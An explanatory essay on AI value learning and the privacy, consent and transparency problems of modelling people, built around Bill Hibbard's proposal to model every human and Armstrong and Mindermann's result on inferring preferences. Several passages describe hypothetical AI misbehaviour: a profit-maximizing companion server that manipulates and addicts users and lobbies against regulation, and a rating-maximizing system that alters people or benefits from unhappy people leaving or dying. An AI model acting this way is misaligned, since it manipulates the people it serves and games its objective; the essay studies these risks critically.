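# Privacy, consent and transparency in AI systems that model people to learn their values

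## How an AI system can learn what a person values

In value learning, an AI system tries to infer what people want or approve of from data about them, so that a designer doesn't have to write it down as rules. This usually means building a model of a person, which is a program that predicts how that person would judge, answer or act. AI safety researchers study value learning because a capable system that pursues badly specified goals could do a lot of harm. Some of their proposals are very ambitious. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, for example, would have the system model every human being, with each person's consent. Companies already do something similar on a small scale, in assistants that remember what their users like.

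Both versions need personal data, and whoever holds a model good enough to serve someone can also use it to predict, and perhaps influence, what that person will do. So trying to build either version raises questions of privacy, consent and transparency from the start.

Take a household assistant that runs the heating, orders groceries and reminds people of things. Its owner, Ruth, lives with her teenage son.

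### Why designers turn away from written rules

Ruth could program the assistant herself. Samsung SmartThings, Google Home and Apple HomeKit all let people set up trigger-action rules, such as "turn on the light when someone is in the living room". Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* that rules suit simple tasks but become a burden as the automation gets more complicated, and that some requests don't translate into a rule at all. "Make the bedroom ready for sleep" means dimmer lights to one person and a cooler room to another. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025) reports that commercial assistants that handle shopping and reminders also struggle with requests that only imply what the person wants.

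Yu and colleagues built IoTGPT, a system that uses stored preferences to fill in details that a request leaves out. A language model splits the request into small tasks, drafts device commands with blanks for the settings, and fills the blanks from what it has learned about the user. Where it has no evidence, it picks a cautious default and flags the choice for review. If it has learned that "cool" means 22°C when this user runs the air conditioner, it applies the same preference to a fan. The stored preferences form a small value profile, a description (in numbers or words) of what one person supposedly values. The user study had only 15 participants, so it shows that the idea can work in a home but gives little evidence of how well it would work for most people.

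Fixed rules do make behaviour easier to predict and test. For that reason Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, kept a few absolute prohibitions in January 2026 when it replaced its list of standalone principles for Claude with a longer document that explains its reasoning. It made the change because it wanted the model to cope with situations that no rule anticipates. The company still specifies these values itself in prose rather than learning them from users. Probably the largest advantage of a written rule is for privacy, because it needs no data about Ruth. To do better than the rule by adapting to her, the assistant has to know something about her.

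### Utility functions

To act on preferences, the assistant needs them in a form it can compute with. This is usually a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. If a warm kitchen at breakfast for one euro gets a 5 and a cold kitchen for nothing gets a 3, the assistant turns on the heating. AI researchers often use a reward function, which scores each step, and the system tries to maximize the total.

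These numbers leave something out. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. A utility function can rank being vaccinated above not being vaccinated, and health above flu, but it has no place for the "because". He proposes to compute the value of an outcome *o* as

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every other outcome x that o affects

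where r(o) is what the outcome is worth in itself and Impact is the difference it makes to the expected value of x. Suppose Ruth heats the bathroom only to prevent mould, which she values at −50, and that heating cuts the chance of mould from 30% to 10%. Then heating is worth 0 + (−5) − (−15) = 10 to her. If she buys a dehumidifier that brings the chance down to 10% with or without heating, the value of heating drops to 0. An assistant that had stored only "heated bathroom: 10" would go on heating.

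### Observed behaviour

The assistant can learn Ruth's values by watching what she does. The main technique is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program starts with behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, where the program starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total reward.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses driving to show how learning a person's preferences differs from plain imitation. A robot could copy an expert's turns, or it could learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which is useful on roads where it has never seen the expert drive. To learn these preferences, the designer chooses features, such as speed limit and stop signs, and an algorithm looks for the weights on those features that best explain what the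 expert did. Typically, the algorithm predicts how someone with the current weights would behave, compares that with the record, adjusts the weights and repeats. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the method in 2000, thought that a reward function often describes behaviour much more concisely than a list of what to do in every situation.

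In Ruth's kitchen, the features might be warmth and money. If an hour of heating costs 80 cents and she turns it on at 16°C but leaves it off at 19°C, the extra warmth is worth more than 80 cents to her at 16°C and less at 19°C. More observations at other prices and temperatures would narrow down how much she values warmth. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) notes that behaviour alone cannot reveal her exact reward function. Even so, the observations would give the assistant a detailed log of when she gets up, goes out and comes home.

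### Stated comparisons

The assistant can also ask Ruth to choose. Plan *a* warms the kitchen before she gets up, and plan *b* waits until she is up and saves some money. Suppose each plan has a hidden score for her, r_a and r_b, and that she usually, though not always, picks the plan with the higher score. The standard formula for this situation, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))

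where e is about 2.718. With r_a = 2 and r_b = 1, the gap is 1, e^−1 is about 0.37, and the probability that she picks plan *a* is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap matters: scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, so the formula can't reveal how much Ruth likes either plan in absolute terms.

In practice the scores are unknown, so developers estimate them from people's choices. If Ruth picks plan *a* nine times out of ten, the gap between the two plans' scores that fits her choices is ln 9, about 2.2. With many different items, developers train a reward model, a program that scores any item shown to it, and choose its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Each recorded choice has a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that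 the model gave it. If the model gave plan *a* 73% and Ruth picks *a*, the penalty is 0.31. If she picks *b*, the penalty is 1.31, and the fitting procedure changes the scores more. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the goal intuitively as making the predicted win rates match the rates at which people actually choose.

(The same mathematics turns up in models of behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for example, consider a person who picks each option with probability proportional to e^(βr), where a larger β means more reliable choices. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.)

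This method has been important in the development of today's chatbots. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) traces it to work by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2017 and describes it as a loop in which developers collect comparisons of the system's recent behaviour, fit a reward model to them, train the system to score well on that model, and repeat. Developers then applied the method to language models, pooling the answers of many raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rejects treating the pooled score as "what humans prefer", because the score depends on which people the developers sampled and on how the fitting procedure combines their disagreements. If 60 raters like a cool bedroom and 40 like a warm one, a single score for "cool bedroom" describes a compromise that may suit neither group.

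### Free conversation

Comparisons are slow when the assistant doesn't yet know what to ask about. Language models make a third source practical, which is conversation with the person. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes each and then predict their answers to new questions from the transcript. The interviews covered which articles people would like to read, when (if ever) it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a program should accept as valid. Depending on the session, GPT-4 invented borderline cases for the person to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended ones.

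In an experiment with 388 participants, interviews often gave the model more useful information than labelled examples or a paragraph people wrote about their preferences. Participants also reported that the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't thought of. But I think a question that helps a person notice a preference may also help create it, whoever asks it.

Later work has trained models to ask better questions, though *TO-GATE* (2025) concedes that it relied on conversations simulated by GPT-4 and that real people may respond differently. AI systems can already interview people at scale. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries talked to an AI interviewer over seven days in December 2025 about what they want and fear from AI. Anthropic, which ran the study, tells participants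 how it will use their answers before they agree to take part. Free conversation is probably the most revealing source, because people explain themselves and, in doing so, mention their health, money and relatives.

### Whose values, and how much data

How much of this material a system needs depends on whose values it is supposed to learn.

A designer may only want an AI system to learn the values that most people share. Ruth's assistant doesn't need a file on her to know that it should not let the pipes freeze or spend a month's rent on groceries. De Font-Reaulx, for example, has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. A designer can learn less obvious shared values from a sample of people, without keeping a profile of any of them. When Anthropic surveyed Americans about AI, opinions on most questions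 did not differ much by party, region or education. However, only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, which is a difficulty for any plan in which such a company learns people's values.

Learning one user's values takes much more detail about far fewer people. The assistant has to know that Ruth likes 22°C and hates being reminded twice. It will also learn a good deal about her son, who eats the groceries and comes home late. He is a third party, someone who appears in another person's data without having agreed to be modelled.

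Modelling everyone individually, as in Hibbard's design, requires a detailed profile of every person. De Font-Reaulx argues that the amount a system needs to know about people also grows with its power. A program that picks the next song needs to know about musical taste, whereas one that could affect almost anything would need to know how people value almost anything, including catastrophes that have never happened. He argues that people's values are connected, so a system can work out many of them from a few basic ones. If he is right, a system might need fairly little data on each person, but collecting less about Ruth would not mean knowing less about her. The system would hold inferred data, which are facts that she never stated and that were worked out from other data.

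### Two accounts of privacy

On one common account, privacy is what the legal philosopher Charles Fried called "the control we have over information about ourselves" (quoted in Shmatikov, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*). On this view, Ruth has privacy as long as she decides who gets her heating log.

Helen Nissenbaum developed a different account of privacy while thinking about shopper cards and closed-circuit television, which record things people do more or less in the open. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) ties privacy to the norms of the setting in which information arises. Judging a flow of information means asking whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is passed on. *Bit by Bit* (section 6.6.3, *Privacy*) gives the example that many people would not mind their doctor sharing their health records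 with another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company.

The accounts lead to different conclusions in cases that matter for value learning. Suppose Ruth clicks "agree" and the assistant's maker passes her sleeping hours to a health insurer. She exercised control, at least formally, yet sharing the data may still violate the norms under which people put a thermostat in their bedroom. Or suppose the assistant infers from her shopping that she is pregnant. She never disclosed that fact, so it is hard to say when she could have controlled it. Nissenbaum's account handles this case better, because the inference reveals a medical fact in a setting where people only meant to buy food.

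Nissenbaum (2007) starts from existing systems of social rules, such as professional confidentiality in law and medicine. This makes the approach weak in new situations. There are no settled rules for a machine that keeps a profile of what its owner cares about, and treating it like a doctor would lead to quite different limits than treating it like a shop or a diary.

### Valid consent

Consent is supposed to make an otherwise unacceptable flow of data acceptable. People usually require it to be informed, voluntary, specific and revocable. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, similarly requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. According to the National Law Review, the organisation using the data must also be able to prove that it obtained consent.

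To give informed consent, a person must know at least who controls the data and for what purposes, according to a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird. Whether consent is voluntary depends partly on what happens if the person refuses. Under Article 7 of the regulation, reprinted in Algolia's *CHAPTER II Principles*, a company weakens its claim to voluntary consent if it makes a service conditional on data processing that the service doesn't need. If the assistant won't start the boiler until Ruth lets its maker analyse her shopping, her consent is hardly voluntary. Consent must also be specific, so if Ruth agrees to a heating log for running the heating, her consent doesn't cover using the log for advertising.

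The regulation lets people withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it, but withdrawal does not make the earlier processing unlawful. Even if Ruth stops the log and deletes it, the weights the assistant fitted to it will remain unless someone removes them too.

In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), Nissenbaum doubts that better privacy notices can fix notice and consent, because the approach assumes that people can understand all the relevant facts when they agree. This objection is stronger for value learning. The most sensitive facts may be ones the system has yet to infer, so even the company can't list them when a user signs up.

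### Openness of design and openness of the profile

"Transparency" can mean two things here. Openness of design means publishing how a system is built, what it is for and who runs it. For example, Anthropic published its full document on Claude's values, and says it did this so that people can tell which of Claude's behaviours the company intended. Openness of the profile means letting a person see, correct and delete what the system has stored about them. IoTGPT offers some of this. Users review the proposed settings before the commands run, and their corrections update the stored preferences.

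A technical description of an AI system and access to one's own profile reveal different things. Ruth could read a complete technical description of her assistant without learning that it has recorded her as willing to put up with a cold house to save money. She could also open her profile and correct that entry without learning that the manufacturer sells the profile to her electricity company.

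## Bill Hibbard's proposal to model every human by consent

Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, proposes that a powerful AI system should model every living person and choose its actions by how those people would rate the results. People would agree to be modeled in return for having their values count. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) sets out the design in equations and then discusses its politics. Hibbard admits in the preface that the design is "collectivist and intrusive" and that his own political instincts are "somewhat libertarian", but he supports it because he thinks the likely alternatives are worse.

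### Omniscience

The alternative that worries him most is an imagined company called Omniscience, which supplies everyone with an electronic companion built into a phone, clothes or jewellery. People use the companion to order food, direct their cars, hear the news, play chess or just talk. All the companions connect to a central server, which combines their data on each customer into a detailed model of society, including who is friends with whom and who influences whom. The server can use this model to predict which products and ideas will spread and to work out how to promote them. The ideas could include policies that favour Omniscience.

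Hibbard contrasts the server with the self-driving cars of 2014. Engineers designed most of such a car's model of its surroundings, and the passengers understood the streets at least as well as the car did. So the engineers could specify safe responses, such as waiting for a cyclist before turning right. But the server learns its model from billions of people, and no human could understand it well enough to add such safeguards. The chief executive gives up and tells the server to maximize profits. It might then start a public movement against AI regulation, make people addicted to their companions, or create social pressure on people without one. None of this requires bad intentions from the chief executive. Adding "but don't harm anyone" wouldn't help much, because someone would still have to decide whether a hard bargain or political lobbying counts as harm.

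In *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2015), Hibbard adds that people will want close relationships with AI systems, and that this closeness makes intrusion and manipulation possible. He thinks prohibiting such relationships would be unrealistic, but hopes that an informed public will demand some regulation of the goals they serve. His own design takes a similar approach, keeping the detailed model of society but replacing profit as the goal with the values of the people in the model.

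### A system that only observes

Hibbard doubts that people can write their values down accurately. He cites experiments in which men chose between two photographs of women's faces and researchers sometimes handed them the one they had rejected. Many of the men readily explained why they had preferred it. He thinks a machine should learn values statistically, and compares this to translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real language overtook those built on linguists' rules. But learning values well takes a powerful AI system, which is only safe if it already has the right values.

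Hibbard's solution, which first appeared in his 2012 paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, is to have one system learn and another act. The designers start by giving each person a surrogate agent, a program that talks only with that person and doesn't communicate with other surrogates. Each surrogate would learn a lot about its own person, but never enough about society to manipulate it.

Meanwhile, an observing system called π_model records these conversations, people's dealings with each other, and their physical surroundings. It does this for as long as the designers choose and takes no part in events. From the record, h_m, it looks for the program q that maximizes

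P(h_m | q) × φ(q)

where P(h_m | q) is the probability that q would have produced the record, and φ(q) is a factor that favours short programs. In the 2012 paper, each extra bit of length divides this factor by 4. Suppose the record is just Ruth answering yes, no and yes. A program in which she says yes 80% of the time gives this record a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program in which she says yes two-thirds of the time does better, with 0.148. If it is one bit longer, though, its score drops to 0.037 relative to the other program's 0.128, and the search prefers the simpler program.

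Hibbard proves that the observing system would report its model accurately. Its score depends only on the record and the program it picks, and the record is complete before it reports anything, so it cannot gain by misreporting. However, the proof does not cover the people who receive the report. They would have a working model of everyone, which is what gave Omniscience its power. Keeping the surrogates apart limits what each one knows, but the observing system recombines all of that knowledge.

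### Asking the modelled people

An acting system, π_act, then takes over and uses the learned model to predict possible futures. It uses the model of each person to rate those futures from 0 to 1. For young children, it uses the models of their parents or guardians. Real people couldn't rate the futures themselves because there would be far too many. Hibbard compares the models to long-married couples, who know each other well enough to finish each other's sentences.

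His starting point is equation 7.7, which defines how person d rates a future z′:

u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)) = Σ P(z″ | z′) w(z″) / Σ P(z″ | z′)

Here h_d(z′) is what d lives through in that future, and u_d(z′) represents d's values in it. Each z″ is one way the questioning could go, P(z″ | z′) is its probability, and w(z″) is the rating d's model gives at the end. Both sums run over the conversations that end with a rating within a time limit. Suppose Ruth's model has a 60% chance of answering 0.8, a 20% chance of answering 0.5, and a 20% chance of not answering in time. Then her rating is (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.725.

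The designers don't need to understand how the model works inside, since the acting system only queries it. Hibbard chose this approach because humans don't know how to explain a person's behaviour by examining such a model. For the same reason, nobody could check the model by looking inside it for that person's values.

### Why present people do the rating

In equation 7.7, the person who rates a future is the person living in it. The acting system could therefore get high ratings by changing people until they like whatever happens. Hibbard illustrates the problem with a drawing of an AI system performing brain surgery on the man it is supposed to help.

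In 2001 Hibbard suggested rewarding machines for the happiness they recognized in human faces, voices and body language. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the suggestion in *Magical Categories*, and Hibbard now accepts that such a machine might alter people to make them express more happiness.

To fix this, he replaces u_d(z′), the values d would hold in the future, with u_d(z_x), the values d holds now. The acting system shows the model of present-day Ruth an interactive simulation of the future, lets her explore it, and records her rating. If the system turned the future Ruth into a contented addict, the present Ruth would presumably give that future a low rating. The system can't determine her exact present state, so it averages over the states that fit the record so far, h_x, weighting each by its probability. The result is u_d(h_x)(h_d(z′)).

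Hibbard concedes that the design is manipulative, and that the manipulation would be subtle if people gave overt manipulation low ratings. He also concedes that people would judge a future less accurately by looking at a simulation of it than by living in it.

People's values change, so the system has to keep learning them. Hibbard asks whether anyone would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, a later comparison with another approach, he says that the system relearns its models of people periodically, perhaps at every time step. Ruth would therefore be agreeing to observation for as long as the system runs, rather than to one long interview.

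### Combining the ratings

The simplest way to combine everyone's ratings is to take the average, as in equation 7.11:

u(h′, z′, h_x) = Σ u_d(h_x)(h_d(z′)) / |D|

where h′ is the history of actions and observations in that future, D is the set of all people and |D| is how many there are. Hibbard compares the limits of 0 and 1 to "one person, one vote". Someone who gives every future the same rating has no influence, since only differences between ratings affect the choice.

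A plain average can sacrifice one person for small gains to many others. Hibbard considers the opposite extreme, which he takes from the philosopher John Rawls: judge each future by its lowest rating. He rejects it because the system would then help only the least contented person, and someone who was inconsolable could make every future look equally bad. His compromise is equation 7.15:

u(h′, z′, h_x) = Σ f(u_d(h_x)(h_d(z′))) / |D|

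The function f always rises, but less and less steeply, so improving a low rating counts for more than improving a high one by the same amount. Hibbard likens this to progressive taxation and leaves the exact choice of f open. The square root, for example, has the right shape except at 0, where its slope is infinite. With it, raising a rating from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.131 to a person's contribution, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.054.

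Suppose three people, A, B and C, face two possible futures, X and Y. X is excellent for A and B but miserable for C, while Y is tolerable for all three.

| Future | A | B | C | Plain average | Average of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.633 | 0.738 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.567 | 0.752 |

The plain average favours X. The square root gives C enough protection for Y to win, though only by a small margin.

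C's protection also depends on honest ratings. If all three people exaggerated, giving their preferred future a 1 and the other a 0, X would win by 0.667 to 0.333. This is a reason to watch how people live as well as talk to them, which is more intrusive.

### The consent contract and the price of refusal

Hibbard calls the observing and acting systems "very intrusive". He thinks people are right to be troubled by the data that governments and companies gather, but he points out that they already consent to a lot of it when they type revealing questions into search engines and carry phones that track their movements. He suggests that the key issue "may be transparency and consent". By transparency he means openness about the architecture and purpose of advanced AI, and by consent he means a contract in which people agree to be modelled "in trade for having their own values represented" in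 the system's choices. He still calls this an area of social risk.

The equations contain no way to refuse this contract. In his chapter on politics, Hibbard suggests adding an opt-out, an arrangement in which the system uses people's data unless they object. It has two levels:

- With a partial opt-out (his level 1), a person doesn't talk to a surrogate. The system still observes them, models them and counts their values, though perhaps less accurately.
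- With a full opt-out (his level 2), a person doesn't talk to a surrogate, and the system observes them only incidentally, for example when someone under observation speaks to them. It doesn't model them or count their values. Their only protection is other people's compassion.

If C chooses the full opt-out, only A and B count, and X wins by 0.949 to 0.775. Compassion for C could reverse this, but only if A and B both lowered their ratings of X from 0.9 to below 0.6.

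If C chooses the partial opt-out, the system has to estimate C's ratings. If it gets C's rating of Y right but estimates C's rating of X at 0.4 instead of 0.1, X wins by 0.843 to 0.752. A much smaller error would be enough, since X wins whenever that estimate is above about 0.13.

A, by contrast, loses nothing by refusing. If A takes the full opt-out and the others stay, Y still wins, by 0.741 to 0.632, and A gains privacy. More generally, people with common preferences can opt out without losing much because others like them are still counted, while people with unusual needs lose the most because nobody else represents them.

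Neither level fits the contract very well. Under the partial opt-out, the system still models people who have refused to cooperate, and the full opt-out gives them no direct say. C can't choose to be counted without being modelled, because the design has no other way of counting anyone. European privacy law requires consent to be freely given, which raises the question of whether people can consent freely when fully opting out means losing their direct say.

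If the system took future departures into account, a full opt-out could also give it an incentive to encourage unhappy people to leave. Without C, for example, the score of X rises from 0.738 to 0.949. When the model predicts that someone will be dead, Hibbard sets that person's rating to 0 instead of removing them from the average, because removing them could reward the system for letting dissatisfied people die. Opting out would need a similar safeguard.

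### What people would get in return

The contract is only attractive if counting people's values produces a system that serves them. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, challenged that assumption two years before the book, in Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*. The dialogue is about whether human values can be turned into a safe goal, and it doesn't discuss consent.

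Hibbard argued that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to learn human values. He said that every reasonable person gives human extinction the lowest possible rating, so a range of methods for combining people's values should produce a system that avoids it. Muehlhauser replied that being able to learn values is different from being motivated to act on them. He compared getting the motivation right in the first superintelligent system to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

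Muehlhauser also denied that everyone ranks extinction last. Some people believe there are fates worse than death, and the philosopher David Benatar has argued that it is better never to have existed. This objection is weak if values are averaged over all of humanity, because a few such people would be heavily outvoted. Muehlhauser's point about specification is harder to answer. A goal can rule out extinction and still permit horrible futures, such as one in which people get everything they want except novelty and relive the same wonderful experience forever. Hibbard answers that an accurate model of human values would reject such futures, but this depends on the modelled people noticing what is wrong during a short simulated visit. Hibbard's 2012 paper does not prove that the acting system avoids all unintended behaviour.

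Hibbard also concedes in the dialogue that some groups want other groups to be subjugated or wiped out, and that designers may need to perform "semantic surgery" to remove such wishes from the data (not from the people themselves) before combining people's values. This affects the contract directly, because people would consent to be modelled without knowing which of their values the designers would keep. Somebody would also have to decide how much to remove.

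### Whether values require intrusion

Hibbard says it is hard to imagine an AI system based on human values that isn't intrusive. But his main safety argument doesn't depend on individual models, since a modest survey would be enough to show that almost everyone rates extinction lowest.

A sample of people could provide estimates of the averages in Hibbard's equations. Because every rating lies between 0 and 1, the average from 10,000 randomly chosen people would usually fall within 0.01 of the average for all of humanity. But a system that acts to maximize the ratings of those 10,000 people has a reason to treat them well and neglect everyone else.

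To avoid this, the sampled people could rate a future without knowing whose place in it they would occupy. This resembles Rawls's "veil of ignorance", under which people choose the rules of a society before they know their own position in it. The system would still need to know a lot about how people live, but it wouldn't need a value profile of each person. People like C would be worse off, because the sample might include nobody who shares C's unusual needs, and the people imagining themselves in C's place would have to guess what C cares about.

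Hibbard seems right about a system that is supposed to weigh each person's own wishes, but wrong about one that only has to avoid outcomes almost everybody would hate. A designer could combine the two approaches by using samples to learn shared values and building detailed profiles only of people who want more personal treatment. Hibbard himself wrote in 2012 that a design that let people minimize their interaction with the AI system while still protecting their interests would be appealing. His partial opt-out partly does this, but people who choose it are still observed.

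### Whether surveillance is coming anyway

Hibbard also argued that his design would add less surveillance than it seems to. He predicted that electronic companions would arrive within about 15 years and be so useful that only a small percentage of people would decline them. He expected that a public afraid of crime and terrorism would accept far more police cameras with face recognition. He concluded that a level of surveillance similar to his proposal's "is probably coming in any case".

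Assistants that remember what their users like already resemble the companions he had in mind. But his forecast is mostly about collecting data, and his design requires much more. Different organisations usually hold people's search histories, phone locations and card payments, and these records show what people did. The acting system needs a single model that predicts how each person would rate any conceivable future. A camera that recognizes Ruth at the station provides very little of the information needed for such a model. Whether anyone combines the separate records depends partly on law, and Hibbard told Muehlhauser that privacy regulations already affect large AI-based services, especially in Europe.

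The forecast also weakens the contract. If the system will observe people whether or not they agree, they have no privacy left to trade for influence and can only choose whether to have that influence.

In the book, Hibbard argues that if people are bound to build AI above the human level, and if any such system will intrude on them and manipulate them, they are best off with one that follows human values. He notes that the writers Bill Joy and Bill McKibben reject the first premise and think humanity should forgo AI, and he says honest people can disagree about this. Even if both premises hold, his conclusion follows only if the shared system replaces other surveillance. If companies and governments keep running their own systems beside it, people will be under more surveillance than before.

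### One shared system or many private ones

People who dislike a central system might prefer to have their own. Hibbard calls this the libertarian approach and thinks it would be dangerous for everyone except the owners. He writes the goal of a privately owned system as

u(h′, z′, h_x) = Σ c(d) u_d(h_x)(h_d(z′))

where c(d) is the weight of person d, and the weights add up to 1. The weight might be proportional to the number of shares that d owns. If A and B each own half of the system and C owns nothing, X wins by 0.9 to 0.6.

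C is then excluded, as with the full opt-out, but gains no privacy. Hibbard argues that a private system could serve its owners better if it knew more about everyone else, so it would watch the general population unless its owners valued other people's privacy. This is his best argument against private systems, because C would be watched without having any say in what the system does.

Designers could forbid a private system from doing anything that lowers another person's rating too much. Enforcing this would require the system to model everybody, which would bring back the intrusion that private ownership was meant to avoid. Designers could instead protect outsiders with ethical rules or measures of physical and mental health, but Hibbard considers rules too ambiguous and says health measures would have to change as people change. He also worries that systems with conflicting goals would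 compete in unpredictable ways. The systems might share their models of people and negotiate a common goal, which could make the competition safer but would also give more parties access to those models.

In the comments on the 2012 dialogue, one reader argued that an AI system built for an exclusive club might not be so bad. The reader's reasoning was that people care about each other at least a little, and that a superintelligent system that devoted even 0.001% of its resources to everyone else's wishes would be far better than extinction. Hibbard's full opt-out relies on the same kind of goodwill. But the reader's argument is about how much outsiders would receive, and they would still have no control over what the owners learn about them or do with that information.

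Hibbard acknowledges that a single shared system would hold absolute power over humanity and would tempt people to abuse it. He calls the choice between one system and many a real dilemma. He thinks there will probably be several systems, each serving its own owners or clients, and that people may then choose which of them can use their data. This would be better for consent, but the guarantee that everyone's values count equally depends on the single shared system, which his forecast makes unlikely. In the interview with Muehlhauser, he admits that the connection between his technical chapters and his chapter on politics is weak.

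### Designers as humanity's agents

The contract requires transparency as well as consent. Hibbard bases the transparency requirement on the relationship between experts and the people they represent. Modern societies depend on specialists who make decisions for others, as lawmakers do for citizens and company managers do for shareholders. He calls these specialists agents, meaning representatives. An agent can always serve their own interests at the expense of the people they represent, and transparency is an essential way to prevent this.

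He then applies the argument to advanced AI. Its effects on humanity would be more profound than those of any earlier technology, so the people who design it or control the resources for it represent the interests of all humanity. Law and public opinion don't yet treat them as humanity's agents, so they may not feel obliged to act in that role. Even those who accept the role will be intensely tempted to use the system for themselves. He concludes that law and public opinion should recognize the role and the public should have access to the design and management of AI. He also wants developers to publish the results of safety tests.

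The argument makes a good case that people who will have to live with an AI system are owed information about it, whether or not they are customers. It supports openness about the system's design more than openness about each person's profile, but C would need to see the profile to discover that the system has put C's rating of X at 0.4. A natural addition would be to let people query their own models and correct the answers, although this kind of openness has had difficulties in real products.

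Citizens can also vote lawmakers out, and shareholders can replace managers. Publishing a design gives the public no comparable power over its designers, so openness has to come with regulation. Hibbard told Muehlhauser that he expects some regulation of AI to be inevitable, but he worries about its quality. The main American banking law of 1933 was 37 pages, and the one of 2010 was 848. He attributes this growth to lawyers protecting the regulated companies, and he expects the lawyers who work on AI laws to have help from the AI systems those laws are supposed to control.

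## Why watching people does not by itself reveal their values

Hibbard's system would observe how people live and also use their stated ratings. Observation alone doesn't show what someone values, because behaviour depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it, and an observer sees only the combined result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this limit for inverse reinforcement learning in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

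### Cake and fruit

Suppose Ruth chooses between cake and fruit 100 times and takes the cake 80 times, while her assistant keeps count. With a factor β for how reliably she acts on her values, the Bradley-Terry formula gives

P(cake) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βΔ))

where Δ is how much more she values cake than fruit. If β is 0, she picks at random, and if β is negative, she tends to pick what she values less.

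For the formula to give 80%, βΔ must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. The data fix this product but neither of the two numbers in it, so very different people fit equally well:

| β | Δ | What Ruth is like |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | Slightly prefers cake and chooses quite reliably |
| 0.1 | 13.9 | Adores cake but barely acts on her values |
| −1 | −1.39 | Prefers fruit but tends to choose against her own values |

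More observations narrow down only the product βΔ. After 100 choices, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.90 to 1.88. After 10,000 choices with the same share of cake, the interval runs from about 1.34 to 1.44, but every row of the table still fits perfectly. Which row is correct matters a lot for what the assistant should do, because a Ruth who prefers fruit might be grateful if it stopped ordering cake.

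Watching her make other kinds of choices doesn't solve the problem either. If β were negative everywhere, she would heat rooms she wanted cold and phone people she disliked, and her log would match that of an ordinary person with the opposite tastes.

### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour in question. So whatever a person does, they might care only about collecting stamps, because their planner could ignore what they care about.

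The proof assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation, which is far more than cameras and logs could provide. Collecting more data would therefore not solve the problem.

Some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Doubling all of Ruth's rewards, for example, would change neither her behaviour nor her ranking of outcomes. Others disappear if the observer can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. But confusing wants with errors can cause very large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever a system does without knowing the reward function, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the worst possible loss.

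### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists have a similar problem when infinitely many curves pass through the same data points, and they usually prefer a simple one. You might hope that this preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor, would rule out the possibility that Ruth dislikes cake but keeps eating it.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Suppose the right explanation of Ruth combines a planner p with a reward function R. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function the way p would treat its negative. Then

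(−p)(−R) = p(R)

so the two minus signs cancel and the behaviour is identical. Since the minus signs add very little to the program, the explanation on which Ruth wants the opposite of everything she really wants is about as simple as the right one.

Some explanations are probably even simpler. For example, Ruth might want nothing and have a planner that outputs her behaviour. Or she might be perfectly rational and get a reward of 1 for doing whatever she actually does. Each of these needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because any correct explanation must reproduce her behaviour when run.

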